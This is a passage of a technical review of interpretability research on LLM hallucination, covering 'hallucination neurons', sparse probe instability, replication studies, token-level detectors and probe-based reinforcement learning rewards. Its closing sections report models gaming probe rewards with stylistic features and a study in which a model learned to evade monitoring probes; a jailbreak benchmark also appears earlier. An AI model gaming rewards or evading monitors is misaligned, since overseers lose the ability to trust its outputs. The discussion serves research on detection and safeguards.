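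Each reply therefore produced two lists of shares. Gao and colleagues labelled a list as positive (y = 1) only if it came from the answer tokens of a wrong reply. Lists from right answers and from the surrounding words were negative (y = 0), so a neuron that is active whenever the model states a fact, or throughout the reply, would not help the classifier. They then trained a linear probe to minimise

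−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

where p is the predicted probability that a list is positive. The sum on the left grows when the probe predicts badly. The term on the right, known as an L1 penalty, makes the probe sparse. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. There are about 160 of them in Mistral 7B and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B, out of some 459,000 in each model.

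A larger λ leaves fewer neurons, so the size of the set is partly the experimenter's choice. Gao and colleagues chose the λ that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. If suppression does little harm on TriviaQA, that is partly because they chose λ to preserve performance on it.

### Detecting wrong answers

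To test the probes, Gao and colleagues sampled one answer to each new question and kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The questions came from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which cover general knowledge, and BioASQ, which covers biomedicine. Another test used questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent, with the random-neuron figure in brackets.

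| Model | Neurons selected per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
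| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On real questions, probes using the selected neurons beat those using random neurons by 7 to 20 points in every model. The probes were trained only on trivia, so the BioASQ column shows that the signal carries over to a specialised subject. But on questions about invented things, the Llama 3.1 8B probe did worse than the one using random neurons, at 43.1% against 50.6%. Gao and colleagues nevertheless say the selected neurons beat random ones in all models and settings.

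Random sets of the same size are also a weak baseline. Nine neurons picked at random from 459,000 are unlikely to carry much information about anything, so outperforming them cannot show whether the information is confined to a few neurons or spread over thousands.

The signal seems to predate chat training. The same probes still separated right from wrong answers better than chance in the base versions of all six models. In most of the models, chat training also changed the weights of the H-neurons less than those of other neurons.

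### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons influence behaviour by multiplying their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model generated text.

The experiment tested a particular explanation of hallucination. A model that invents an answer gives the user what the user asked for at the expense of the truth, and Gao and colleagues see this as one case of "over-compliance". If H-neurons encode over-compliance, scaling them should also change how often the model goes along with users in other ways. The researchers used four benchmarks:

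| Benchmark | What the model receives | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A passage containing made-up information, and a question about it | Giving the answer that the passage supports |
| Sycophancy | An objection to its own correct answer, followed by "Are you sure?" | Changing to a wrong answer |
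| Jailbreak | One of 390 forbidden requests, inside a text designed to get round safety training | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with α on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. At that rate, silencing the neurons completely would reduce compliance by only two or three points. Some of the trends were not linear. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, sycophancy first rose with α and then fell, perhaps because strong amplification pushes activations outside their usual range. Gao and colleagues write that simple suppression or amplification is "insufficient for effective control".

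Their evidence for a causal role is incomplete because they used random neurons as a baseline for detection but did not scale any random neurons. Tripling some other small set might have had a similar effect. In FaithEval, the model is told to answer based on the passage, and the answer supported by the passage is scored as correct, so more "compliance" there could also simply mean that the model is following instructions better.

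Nguyen's blog post *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* supplies the missing control for one model, Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen repeated the search and found 38 neurons. Amplifying them raised compliance on FaithEval by 6.3 points, while scaling random neurons had no effect. This suggests the effect is specific to the selected neurons, although 86% of the benchmark's answers stayed the same at every scaling strength.

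Nguyen found that the jailbreak effect shrank when the model could write for longer. With replies cut off after 256 tokens, as in the original experiment, scaling up the neurons raised the share of harmful replies by 6.2 points. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the increase was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Many replies opened with disclaimers and reached the harmful part only after the 256-token cut-off. Scaling up the neurons shortened the disclaimers, so more of the harmful content fell within the first 256 tokens. But the share of replies with highly actionable harmful content also rose, from 3.8% to 14.0%.

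### Why an L1 penalty makes arbitrary choices

Nguyen noticed that the neuron with the largest weight in the probe disappeared from the list under a looser L1 penalty. Because of the form of this penalty, a sparse probe tends to keep one of two correlated neurons and drop the other, as in the invented example with neurons A and B.

Take the extreme case in which the activations x of A and B are always identical. The probe's score depends on w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x, so its predictions depend only on the total weight. If the best total is 1, every way of dividing it fits the data equally well, and only the penalty can favour one division over another:

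| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty: sum of absolute weights | L2 penalty: sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so the objective doesn't favor A or B. An L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, is lowest when the two neurons share the weight equally. A small difference in activations would break the tie under L1. If A's activations were 1% larger than B's throughout, A would need 1% less weight to make the same contribution to the score, and the solution with the lowest penalty would put all the weight on A.

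Real neurons are similar rather than identical. For each neuron j, let

gⱼ = Σ (y − p) xⱼ

where the sum runs over the training examples. This measures how closely the neuron's activation tracks the errors that the probe still makes. Once training has finished, gⱼ is equal in size to λ for every neuron with a non-zero weight and no larger than λ for every neuron with a weight of zero. Suppose that A tracks the errors slightly better than B at the start. As the weight on A grows, the probe corrects the errors that A can predict, and gₐ shrinks until it reaches λ. Because B carries nearly the same information, its own g shrinks too, usually to below λ, and B's weight stays at zero.

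Such near-ties are common with hundreds of thousands of neurons and a few thousand answers, so a neuron may get a weight of zero only because the probe already includes a similar one.

### How many other neurons would do

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, by researchers at Trakya University and Great Ormond Street Hospital, retested the H-neuron claim with this problem in mind. They tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, on questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Their five checks covered correlated neurons, resampling, agreement between L1 and L2, random neurons as a baseline for interventions, and overlap between datasets and models.

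The re-test replicated the detection result. In Gemma 3 4B, nine neurons detected wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.81, and eight detected wrong biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.97. On NQ-Open, the AUROC was only 0.63. Unlike the original study, the re-test counted refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model declined all ten times would count as a hallucination. The probes may therefore partly detect refusals rather than hallucinations.

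The researchers say that their results exceed the original ones, but the figures are not comparable. The re-test's gap of 0.31 on trivia is an AUROC minus 0.5, the score for guessing. Gao and colleagues' gap of 14.9 points for the same model is the difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers, allows a closer comparison. By that measure, probes trained on trivia scored 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open in the re-test, compared with 77%, 71% and 71% in the original.

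The other checks gave little support to the idea that the selected neurons are special:

| Questions (Gemma 3 4B) | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | Average overlap between resampled selections | Also among the top neurons under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were closely correlated with at least one neuron outside the set. A correlation of 0.7 means that two neurons share about half their variance, so not every correlated neuron would be an equally good detector, and the researchers did not test them as replacements. L1 and L2 would be expected to disagree if the neurons form correlated groups, because L2 spreads a group's weight over all its members, and the neuron that L1 happened to keep may no longer rank near the top.

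Applying a probe to a different dataset gives better evidence that different sets of neurons can substitute for one another by picking up much of the same signal. The searches on NQ-Open and BioASQ selected no neurons in common, yet the NQ-Open probe detected wrong BioASQ answers with an AUROC of 0.81. No neuron was selected for all three datasets, although one in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ and again in MedGemma.

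Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, obtained a similar stability score in five other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they retrained each probe with different random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by 0.467 on average. They take this as a sign that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, whereas under the re-test's criterion any score below 0.7 is a warning. Both interpretations can be right, because an overlap of 0.47 means that two lists of ten neurons share about six. That is far more than chance would produce, but too few for either to be the definitive list of hallucination neurons.

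### Random neurons in medical models

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared selected neurons with much larger random sets. They asked three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, roughly 21,000 questions from four medical datasets. They trained probes on the neurons of a single layer at the point where the model begins its answer.

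Selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets smaller than about 50, and random sets had caught up by about 300 neurons. The table gives AUROCs. Its last column, calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers, is for a hypothetical detector that knows only which dataset a question came from.

| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | All neurons in the layer | Dataset only |
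|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that many neurons carry overlapping information about hallucination, but the last column suggests a simpler explanation for some of the results. A probe can score well by recognising the type of question, because error rates differed widely between datasets. BioMistral, for example, was wrong on 61% of one set of exam questions but under 5% of a set of questions about research abstracts. A few hundred random neurons are probably enough to recognise the question type. Within the two sets of exam questions, PMC-LLaMA's probes reached only 0.60 and 0.59. Llama's reached 0.86 and 0.79, which is better evidence of a signal about the answer itself.

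The study also shows that the list of "best" neurons depends on the method. The researchers ranked neurons by raw activation and by share of the layer's output. The two measures detected errors almost equally well, but their top 50 neurons overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.04. Both rankings scored each neuron separately, without an L1 penalty, so the penalty is not the only source of instability. With an L1 penalty, the researchers kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons in a single layer, between 15% and 27% of the total. Gao and colleagues' figure of under 0.1% therefore depends on the data and the strength of the penalty.

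### Wrong answers of different kinds

If many neurons carried one general signal of error, a probe trained on any subject should work on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this with trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgements and computer code. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects, which is only a little better than guessing. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in each direction.

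Vaddi and Vaddi infer that models have different hallucination mechanisms for different kinds of knowledge, but several of their tasks have little to do with made-up facts. In the finance task, the model labels a sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and in the code task it judges whether a program has a security flaw. If a model answers "yes" too often on such a task, most of its errors will be "yes" answers, and a probe can detect them by detecting "yes". That probe would fail, or even score below chance, on a task where the model answers "no" too often. This could explain some of the scores far below 0.5, such as 0.21 for one probe trained on code and tested on moral judgements, though some of the test sets were also very small. In the re-test, by contrast, every probe trained on one of the three sets of factual questions and tested on another did better than chance.

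Even within a single kind of answer, a probe that detects one type of error may not detect another. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5 32B for academic references from memory and checked each part against a database. Probes for wrong authors, titles, years, venues and DOIs had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the part of the reference they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other parts.

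### Whether suppression reduces errors

Gao and colleagues' scaling benchmarks measured compliance, not wrong answers to ordinary questions. Three later studies set selected neurons to zero and counted errors directly. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment, which covered three models and all six subjects, the error rate changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Tripling the neurons' activations had no significant effect either. The two other studies reported accuracy with and without the selected neurons:

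| Source | Model and task | Unchanged | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | MedGemma 4B, biomedical questions | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, titles | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
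| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, years | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, venues | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, DOIs | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

In the re-test, suppressing the "hallucination neurons" made the models slightly less accurate. The researchers treat this statistically significant drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, but their significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model. In Gemma, suppression lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it by 1.4. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like mild damage than control over the error rate.

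The re-test counts a refusal as an incorrect answer, so its accuracy figures alone can't show whether the over-compliance explanation is right. If suppressing the neurons made a model more willing to decline, the model would give fewer correct answers but also make fewer false statements, and the accuracy figures would not reflect the drop in false statements.

Vankadaru and colleagues tried to steer their medical models with the most predictive neurons and with two directions computed from the activations. Targeted steering did not do significantly better than the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and stronger steering did not make answers more or less correct. The researchers intervened at only one layer, and some comparisons included fewer than 50 wrong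 answers, too few to reveal a modest benefit.

The gains for titles and authors in Chen and colleagues' study are the main evidence that suppression can help. To avoid the arbitrary choices of a pure L1 penalty, the researchers selected neurons with an elastic net, which adds a small L2 penalty so that correlated neurons tend to be selected together. They repeated the search on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the runs. This left between 30 and 224 neurons for each part of the reference, out of 1.77 million.

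Better selection may explain the gains, but the test was small. Each condition covered about 100 references, so an improvement of six points represents about six references. Suppressing the selected neurons had no more benefit for venues than suppressing random ones, and it slightly lowered accuracy on years. Across the five parts of a reference, the advantage over random neurons had a p-value of 0.062, and the lowest possible value with only five pairs was 1/32, or 0.031. Quadrupling the title neurons' activations cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but it also cut author accuracy to zero, which suggests general damage. Oddly, setting so few random neurons to zero lowered title accuracy by 16 points, whereas random neurons made almost no difference in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment. If an arbitrary change can shift accuracy on these 100 references that much, a gain of six points could be noise.

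## Probes that flag false statements, and training on their signal

The searches for hallucination neurons looked for signs of error throughout the network but did not try to identify which step of answering had gone wrong. Researchers have a fairly detailed account of those steps for simple facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it from a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues. When a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of", its early layers add attributes of Obama to the residual stream at his name. Attention heads in the middle layers then move this information to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The upper layers select the attribute that fits the prompt, and the model writes "Honolulu".

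### Two points of failure

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) asked where factual recall fails. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions to three open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters and sorted the wrong answers into two types. In an "enrichment" error, the model never retrieves the right answer from its lower feed-forward blocks. In an "extraction" error, it retrieves the answer, but attention in the upper layers fails to select it.

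To tell the two apart, they used the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output weights directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers, to see which tokens it favours. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at the subject's last token in at least one layer, they counted the error as an extraction error. By this test, extraction accounted for 78% of errors in Llama 2, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J. The threshold is generous, because in Llama 2 the answer only has to rank among the top 320 tokens in one of 32 layers. A common answer might therefore qualify even if the model does not connect it with the subject.

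Yu and colleagues then used a variant of causal tracing. They kept only the noise that turned the model towards the right answer, and swapped single activations between the noisy run and the original one. Lower feed-forward blocks at the subject had the most effect on enrichment errors, and upper attention at the last token had the most effect on extraction errors. These are broad regions of the network rather than individual neurons. Noise also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, so for enrichment errors it may only have weakened the wrong answer relative to the right one.

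Other measurements support the distinction between extraction and enrichment errors. In extraction errors, the subject was strongly associated with both the right and wrong answers, but more strongly with the wrong one (1.69 against 1.17, measured by the inner product of the input vectors). In enrichment errors, both associations were weaker, at 0.81 and 0.47. Noise shifted the model towards the right answer in 55% of trials for extraction errors and 14% for enrichment errors, as expected if the model was already close to choosing the right answer in extraction errors. Yu and colleagues also write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but their figures show that the models were slightly more certain.

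They used these findings to design a training objective that strengthens the right answer in the feed-forward blocks and favours it over the wrong one in attention. Llama 2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded questions from a set it had previously got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept 95.5% of its earlier correct answers, compared with 82.3%. However, the training data had included the same questions in their original wording, with the answers. The result suggests that the method teaches a model particular facts well, but it doesn't show whether the model hallucinates less on questions outside the training set.

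### A probe for every token

A detector can flag false statements without identifying the step that failed. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built one that scores each token as the model writes it. They targeted entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text. A false claim about how two real people are related may contain no false entity, so the method can miss it.

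The researchers created training data by having models write long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, marked the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labelled each entity as supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream, about 95% of the way through the layers, to estimate the probability that each token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

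This choice also shaped the training. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, and a probe that had to flag every token in the phrase would learn from many misleading examples. Obeso and colleagues therefore used a loss with two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) × (errors on individual tokens) + ω × (errors on the highest-scoring token of each entity)

They raised ω from 0 to 1 during training. The first part gives the probe many examples to start from, and the second lets it focus on the token that contains the mistake.

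In a second version, they also trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's own weights. The adapters improve detection, but the probe then reads a modified model, which can write different text from the original. A penalty on changes to the output kept these differences small.

The researchers compared both probes with measures of the model's uncertainty. One of these, semantic entropy, requires sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across those groups. The table gives AUROCs for the probes and, in each row, for the best of three uncertainty measures.

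| Test set | Model | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| LongFact | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
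| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Semantic entropy was the best uncertainty measure on LongFact with the 70B model. The mathematics result is the most surprising, because the training data contained no mathematics and the solutions contain few entities to check. The probe seems to respond to something broader than invented names.

The probe's advantage over uncertainty depends on the task. On trivia, the linear probe did slightly worse than uncertainty in the 8B model. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the model's confidence in its answer beat linear probes on trivia by 0.02 to 0.10 in all five models tested with 410 million to 7 billion parameters. Uncertainty is harder to interpret in a long answer, because it may be about how to phrase a sentence rather than about the facts in it.

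Even the better probe makes many mistakes. At a threshold that flags 10% of true entities, it catches 72% of the false ones in Llama 3.3 70B's long answers. If 20 of the 100 entities in a text were false, it would flag about 14 of them along with 8 true ones. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop the model mid-answer and make it decline whenever a token's score passed a threshold. This raised accuracy on the questions the model still answered, but meaningfully reducing hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

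The labels contain errors too. To measure how many, the researchers planted known mistakes in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 729 of the 904 mistakes (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. In a separate check of 50 entities, a person agreed with Claude's label 84% of the time. The researchers labelled the test set the same way, so a probe that repeated Claude's mistakes would be marked correct. Errors in automatic labels are a common problem. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic and human labels for 900 short answers and found that the automatic labels agreed with people much less than people agreed with one another.

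### What the probe reads

The probes that Obeso and colleagues trained probably register whether a statement fits the knowledge of the model reading it, rather than the moment when recall fails and the model starts to invent. When each model was fed text that other models had written, the probes with adapters still worked, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own text. The model with the probe had not produced these false statements, so the probe could not have been detecting that model's invention. Probes on larger models did better, which also supports this explanation.

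*Grounding Probes* (2026) similarly reports that, in answers that should stick to supplied documents, probes can detect unsupported statements using only the hidden states of a separate observer model. It also warns that when the training and test data follow the same labelling rules, good test results cannot show whether a probe tracks support in the documents or the labellers' habits.

Cheang and colleagues tested more directly whether such signals reflect truth. They argue that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something about the subject. To adapt their example, a model that strongly associates Obama with Chicago could write that he worked there, which is true, or that he was born there, which is false. If both statements come from the same association, the activations may look alike. The paper uses "studied in Chicago" as the true statement, but this is an error,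 since Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

To test this, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete a sentence about each of 12,293 facts from Wikidata. For every completion, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the probabilities of the next word shifted. A large shift means the answer depended on the subject. They called a wrong answer "associated" if its shift was larger than the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

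They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each type of error from right answers. The table gives their AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
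| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

In Llama, every signal detected unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROCs for associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69. The popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the activations did, which suggests that much of what the probes detect is unfamiliarity with the subject.

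Associated errors resemble right answers partly because Cheang and colleagues only counted a wrong answer as an associated error if it depended on the subject more than the average right answer did. They acknowledge this for their measurements of attention. However, they also corrupted the stream at the subject and at the end of the prompt, which they had not done for the labelling, and again found similar effects on right answers and associated errors. The selection also did not rule out a separate signal of truth, so the probes could have used a strong one if the models had carried it. The best score of 0.69 leaves room for a weak signal, which training on more than 2,000 examples might reveal.

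A good overall score can hide this weakness. When a detector faces a mixture of error types, its AUROC is the average of its scores on each type, weighted by how common the type is. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors. A probe that matched the best score on each type would therefore have an overall AUROC of

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

Obeso and colleagues report something close to this for long answers, although they did not divide errors this way and their proportions may differ. Associated errors are also more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up about 29% of Llama's errors on the most popular subjects and about 1% on the least popular.

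The distinction also affects attempts to train a model to decline. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each answer with a refusal, and on 1,000 unchanged right answers. The model then declined 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated errors. It declined only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of those it had previously answered correctly. When the training used associated errors instead, the model still declined only 33% of new questions of that type. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Karpathy's papers may be similar, because a familiar name seemed to suppress the model's default "can't answer" features.

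Errors of this kind also occur outside small open models. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave a version of Claude questions with two candidate answers, and separately asked it about the two facts needed to choose between them. Of its wrong choices, 61% were on questions where it knew both facts, and at most 5.5% were on questions where it knew neither. A detector that looks for missing knowledge would probably miss most of these errors.

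### From detecting errors to rewarding corrections

If a probe's direction encoded what the model represents as true, steering along it might correct errors. Roy and colleagues tried this in seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters and corrected none of the wrong trivia answers at any of six steering strengths. The test was demanding because they steered at only one layer and one position and counted only correct answers as successes, so a model that declined to answer more often would still have scored zero. It is also unclear how a direction that marks an answer as doubtful could supply the missing fact.

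Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a source of training feedback instead. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, a scoring system rewards the better ones, and training makes those more probable. Checking each factual claim with a web search is slow and expensive, so the team trained probes to imitate the checker. The "features" of the title are whatever these probes read from the activations, rather than SAE features. They applied the method to Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, in four steps:

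1. Gemma wrote long answers to questions from LongFact++, a set that Obeso and colleagues had built. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, marked the claims and judged whether each was true. The researchers then trained one probe to find where a claim begins and ends and another to estimate whether it is false.
2. Whenever the second probe flagged a claim, a separate prompt asked Gemma to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and to write the accompanying text.
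3. Two further probes scored the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. The researchers had trained them on Gemini's judgements of earlier attempts. They multiplied the probe's score by ratings for readability and relevance, which the original Gemma supplied in writing, to get the reward.
4. Over 360 rounds of reinforcement learning, Gemma's weights changed so that responses with high rewards became more probable.

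When the trained model answers a new question, the probes keep running. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 possible responses, the reward probes help choose one, and the system inserts it into the text before the model continues. Together, training and monitoring reduced false claims by 58%. For every 100 false claims that the original model would make, the reduction breaks down like this:

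| Source of the reduction | False claims removed | False claims left |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors on its own | 10 | 90 |
| Inserted corrections improve the text that follows | 35 | 55 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve flagged errors | 13 | 42 |

Only the first row applies to someone who downloads the trained model and runs it without the probes. That row still shows a real change in behaviour by the study's measure. The model made about 63 claims per answer, as before, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. Its scores stayed within about a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks, and fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on the tenth, a test of general knowledge called MMLU.

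The largest part, 35 points, comes from the effect of corrections on later text. Once the model has corrected a wrong date, for example, it is less likely to build further claims on it. Seeing its own corrections may also make it more careful. Much of this effect does not require training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, reports a 24.9-point reduction from this effect in the original Gemma when the same system inserted corrections into its text. The original Gemma's overall reduction was about 31%, more than half of the headline figure.

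The last 13 points depend on catching and handling individual errors. The probe that detects false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, but in use it caught only 56% of false claims, and about 85% of the claims it flagged were false. In validation, Gemini had already marked where each claim began and ended, whereas in use another probe had to find those boundaries. Of the errors caught this way, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. A reader who sees a retraction learns that the claim is unreliable, but not what the right fact is.

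### Supervision instead of a dial

Steering works only if changing the model's activations along the chosen direction improves the output, whereas a reward only has to be higher for better responses. Training then adjusts whichever weights raise the reward, without anyone having to identify them. A signal can therefore be useful for training even if it plays no part in causing hallucination, so the success of Prasad and colleagues does not show where in Gemma hallucination arises.

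It does show that Gemma's activations contain information that the model fails to express when asked. When the researchers had the original Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and chose among 256 candidates by those ratings, the choices succeeded almost 15 percentage points less often than choices made with the probes. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 rounds cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

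*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) compares reading a probe's signal, steering with it and training on it, using a small model (0.5 billion parameters) and arithmetic puzzles whose answers a program can check exactly. A linear probe distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Choosing the best of 16 attempts by the probe's score raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along a random one. When the probe's score was the only reward, accuracy fell by 25 points because the model learned to produce stylistic features that happened to accompany right answers. Multiplying the probe's score by the result of the exact check prevented this drop, because a wrong solution then received little or no reward, whatever its probe score.

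### Whether training spoils the probe

A model can exploit a probe by changing its activations so that the probe no longer recognises a false claim, or by finding wording that scores well without being true. Prasad and colleagues guarded against the first by computing rewards on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which processes the trained model's text. The reward probes never receive the trained model's own activations during training, so altering them does not by itself raise the reward. This does not prevent the second exploit, which Yeung and Ramaswamy's model used. The ratings for readability and relevance may block some of it, but unlike the exact check for arithmetic, they do not test whether a correction is true.

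As another protection, Goodfire's design bases its rewards on different probes, which score corrections, and does not penalise the model for setting off the detector, so the model gains nothing by hiding errors from the detector. In the closest outside test, reported in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised a small model when probes on its live activations flagged its output. They found that the model could learn to evade such probes and that the method did little to reduce hallucination in biographies.

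Two other studies have used internal signals as rewards, but neither repeats Goodfire's experiment. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses attention signals in systems that look up documents before answering. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that selecting a robot's actions by SAE features raised the internal score without making the robot more successful.

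An independent test of the 58% figure would be valuable for two reasons. First, Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the final results, with much the same prompts. If Gemini tends to miss a certain kind of false claim, the probes may have learned to miss it too, and the evaluation would not catch the error. The researchers checked samples by hand, but a different grader would be a stronger safeguard. Second, the researchers all work for Goodfire, which, according to its *Intentional design*, exists to "advance and apply" interpretability and has a commercial interest in showing that the technology can improve models.

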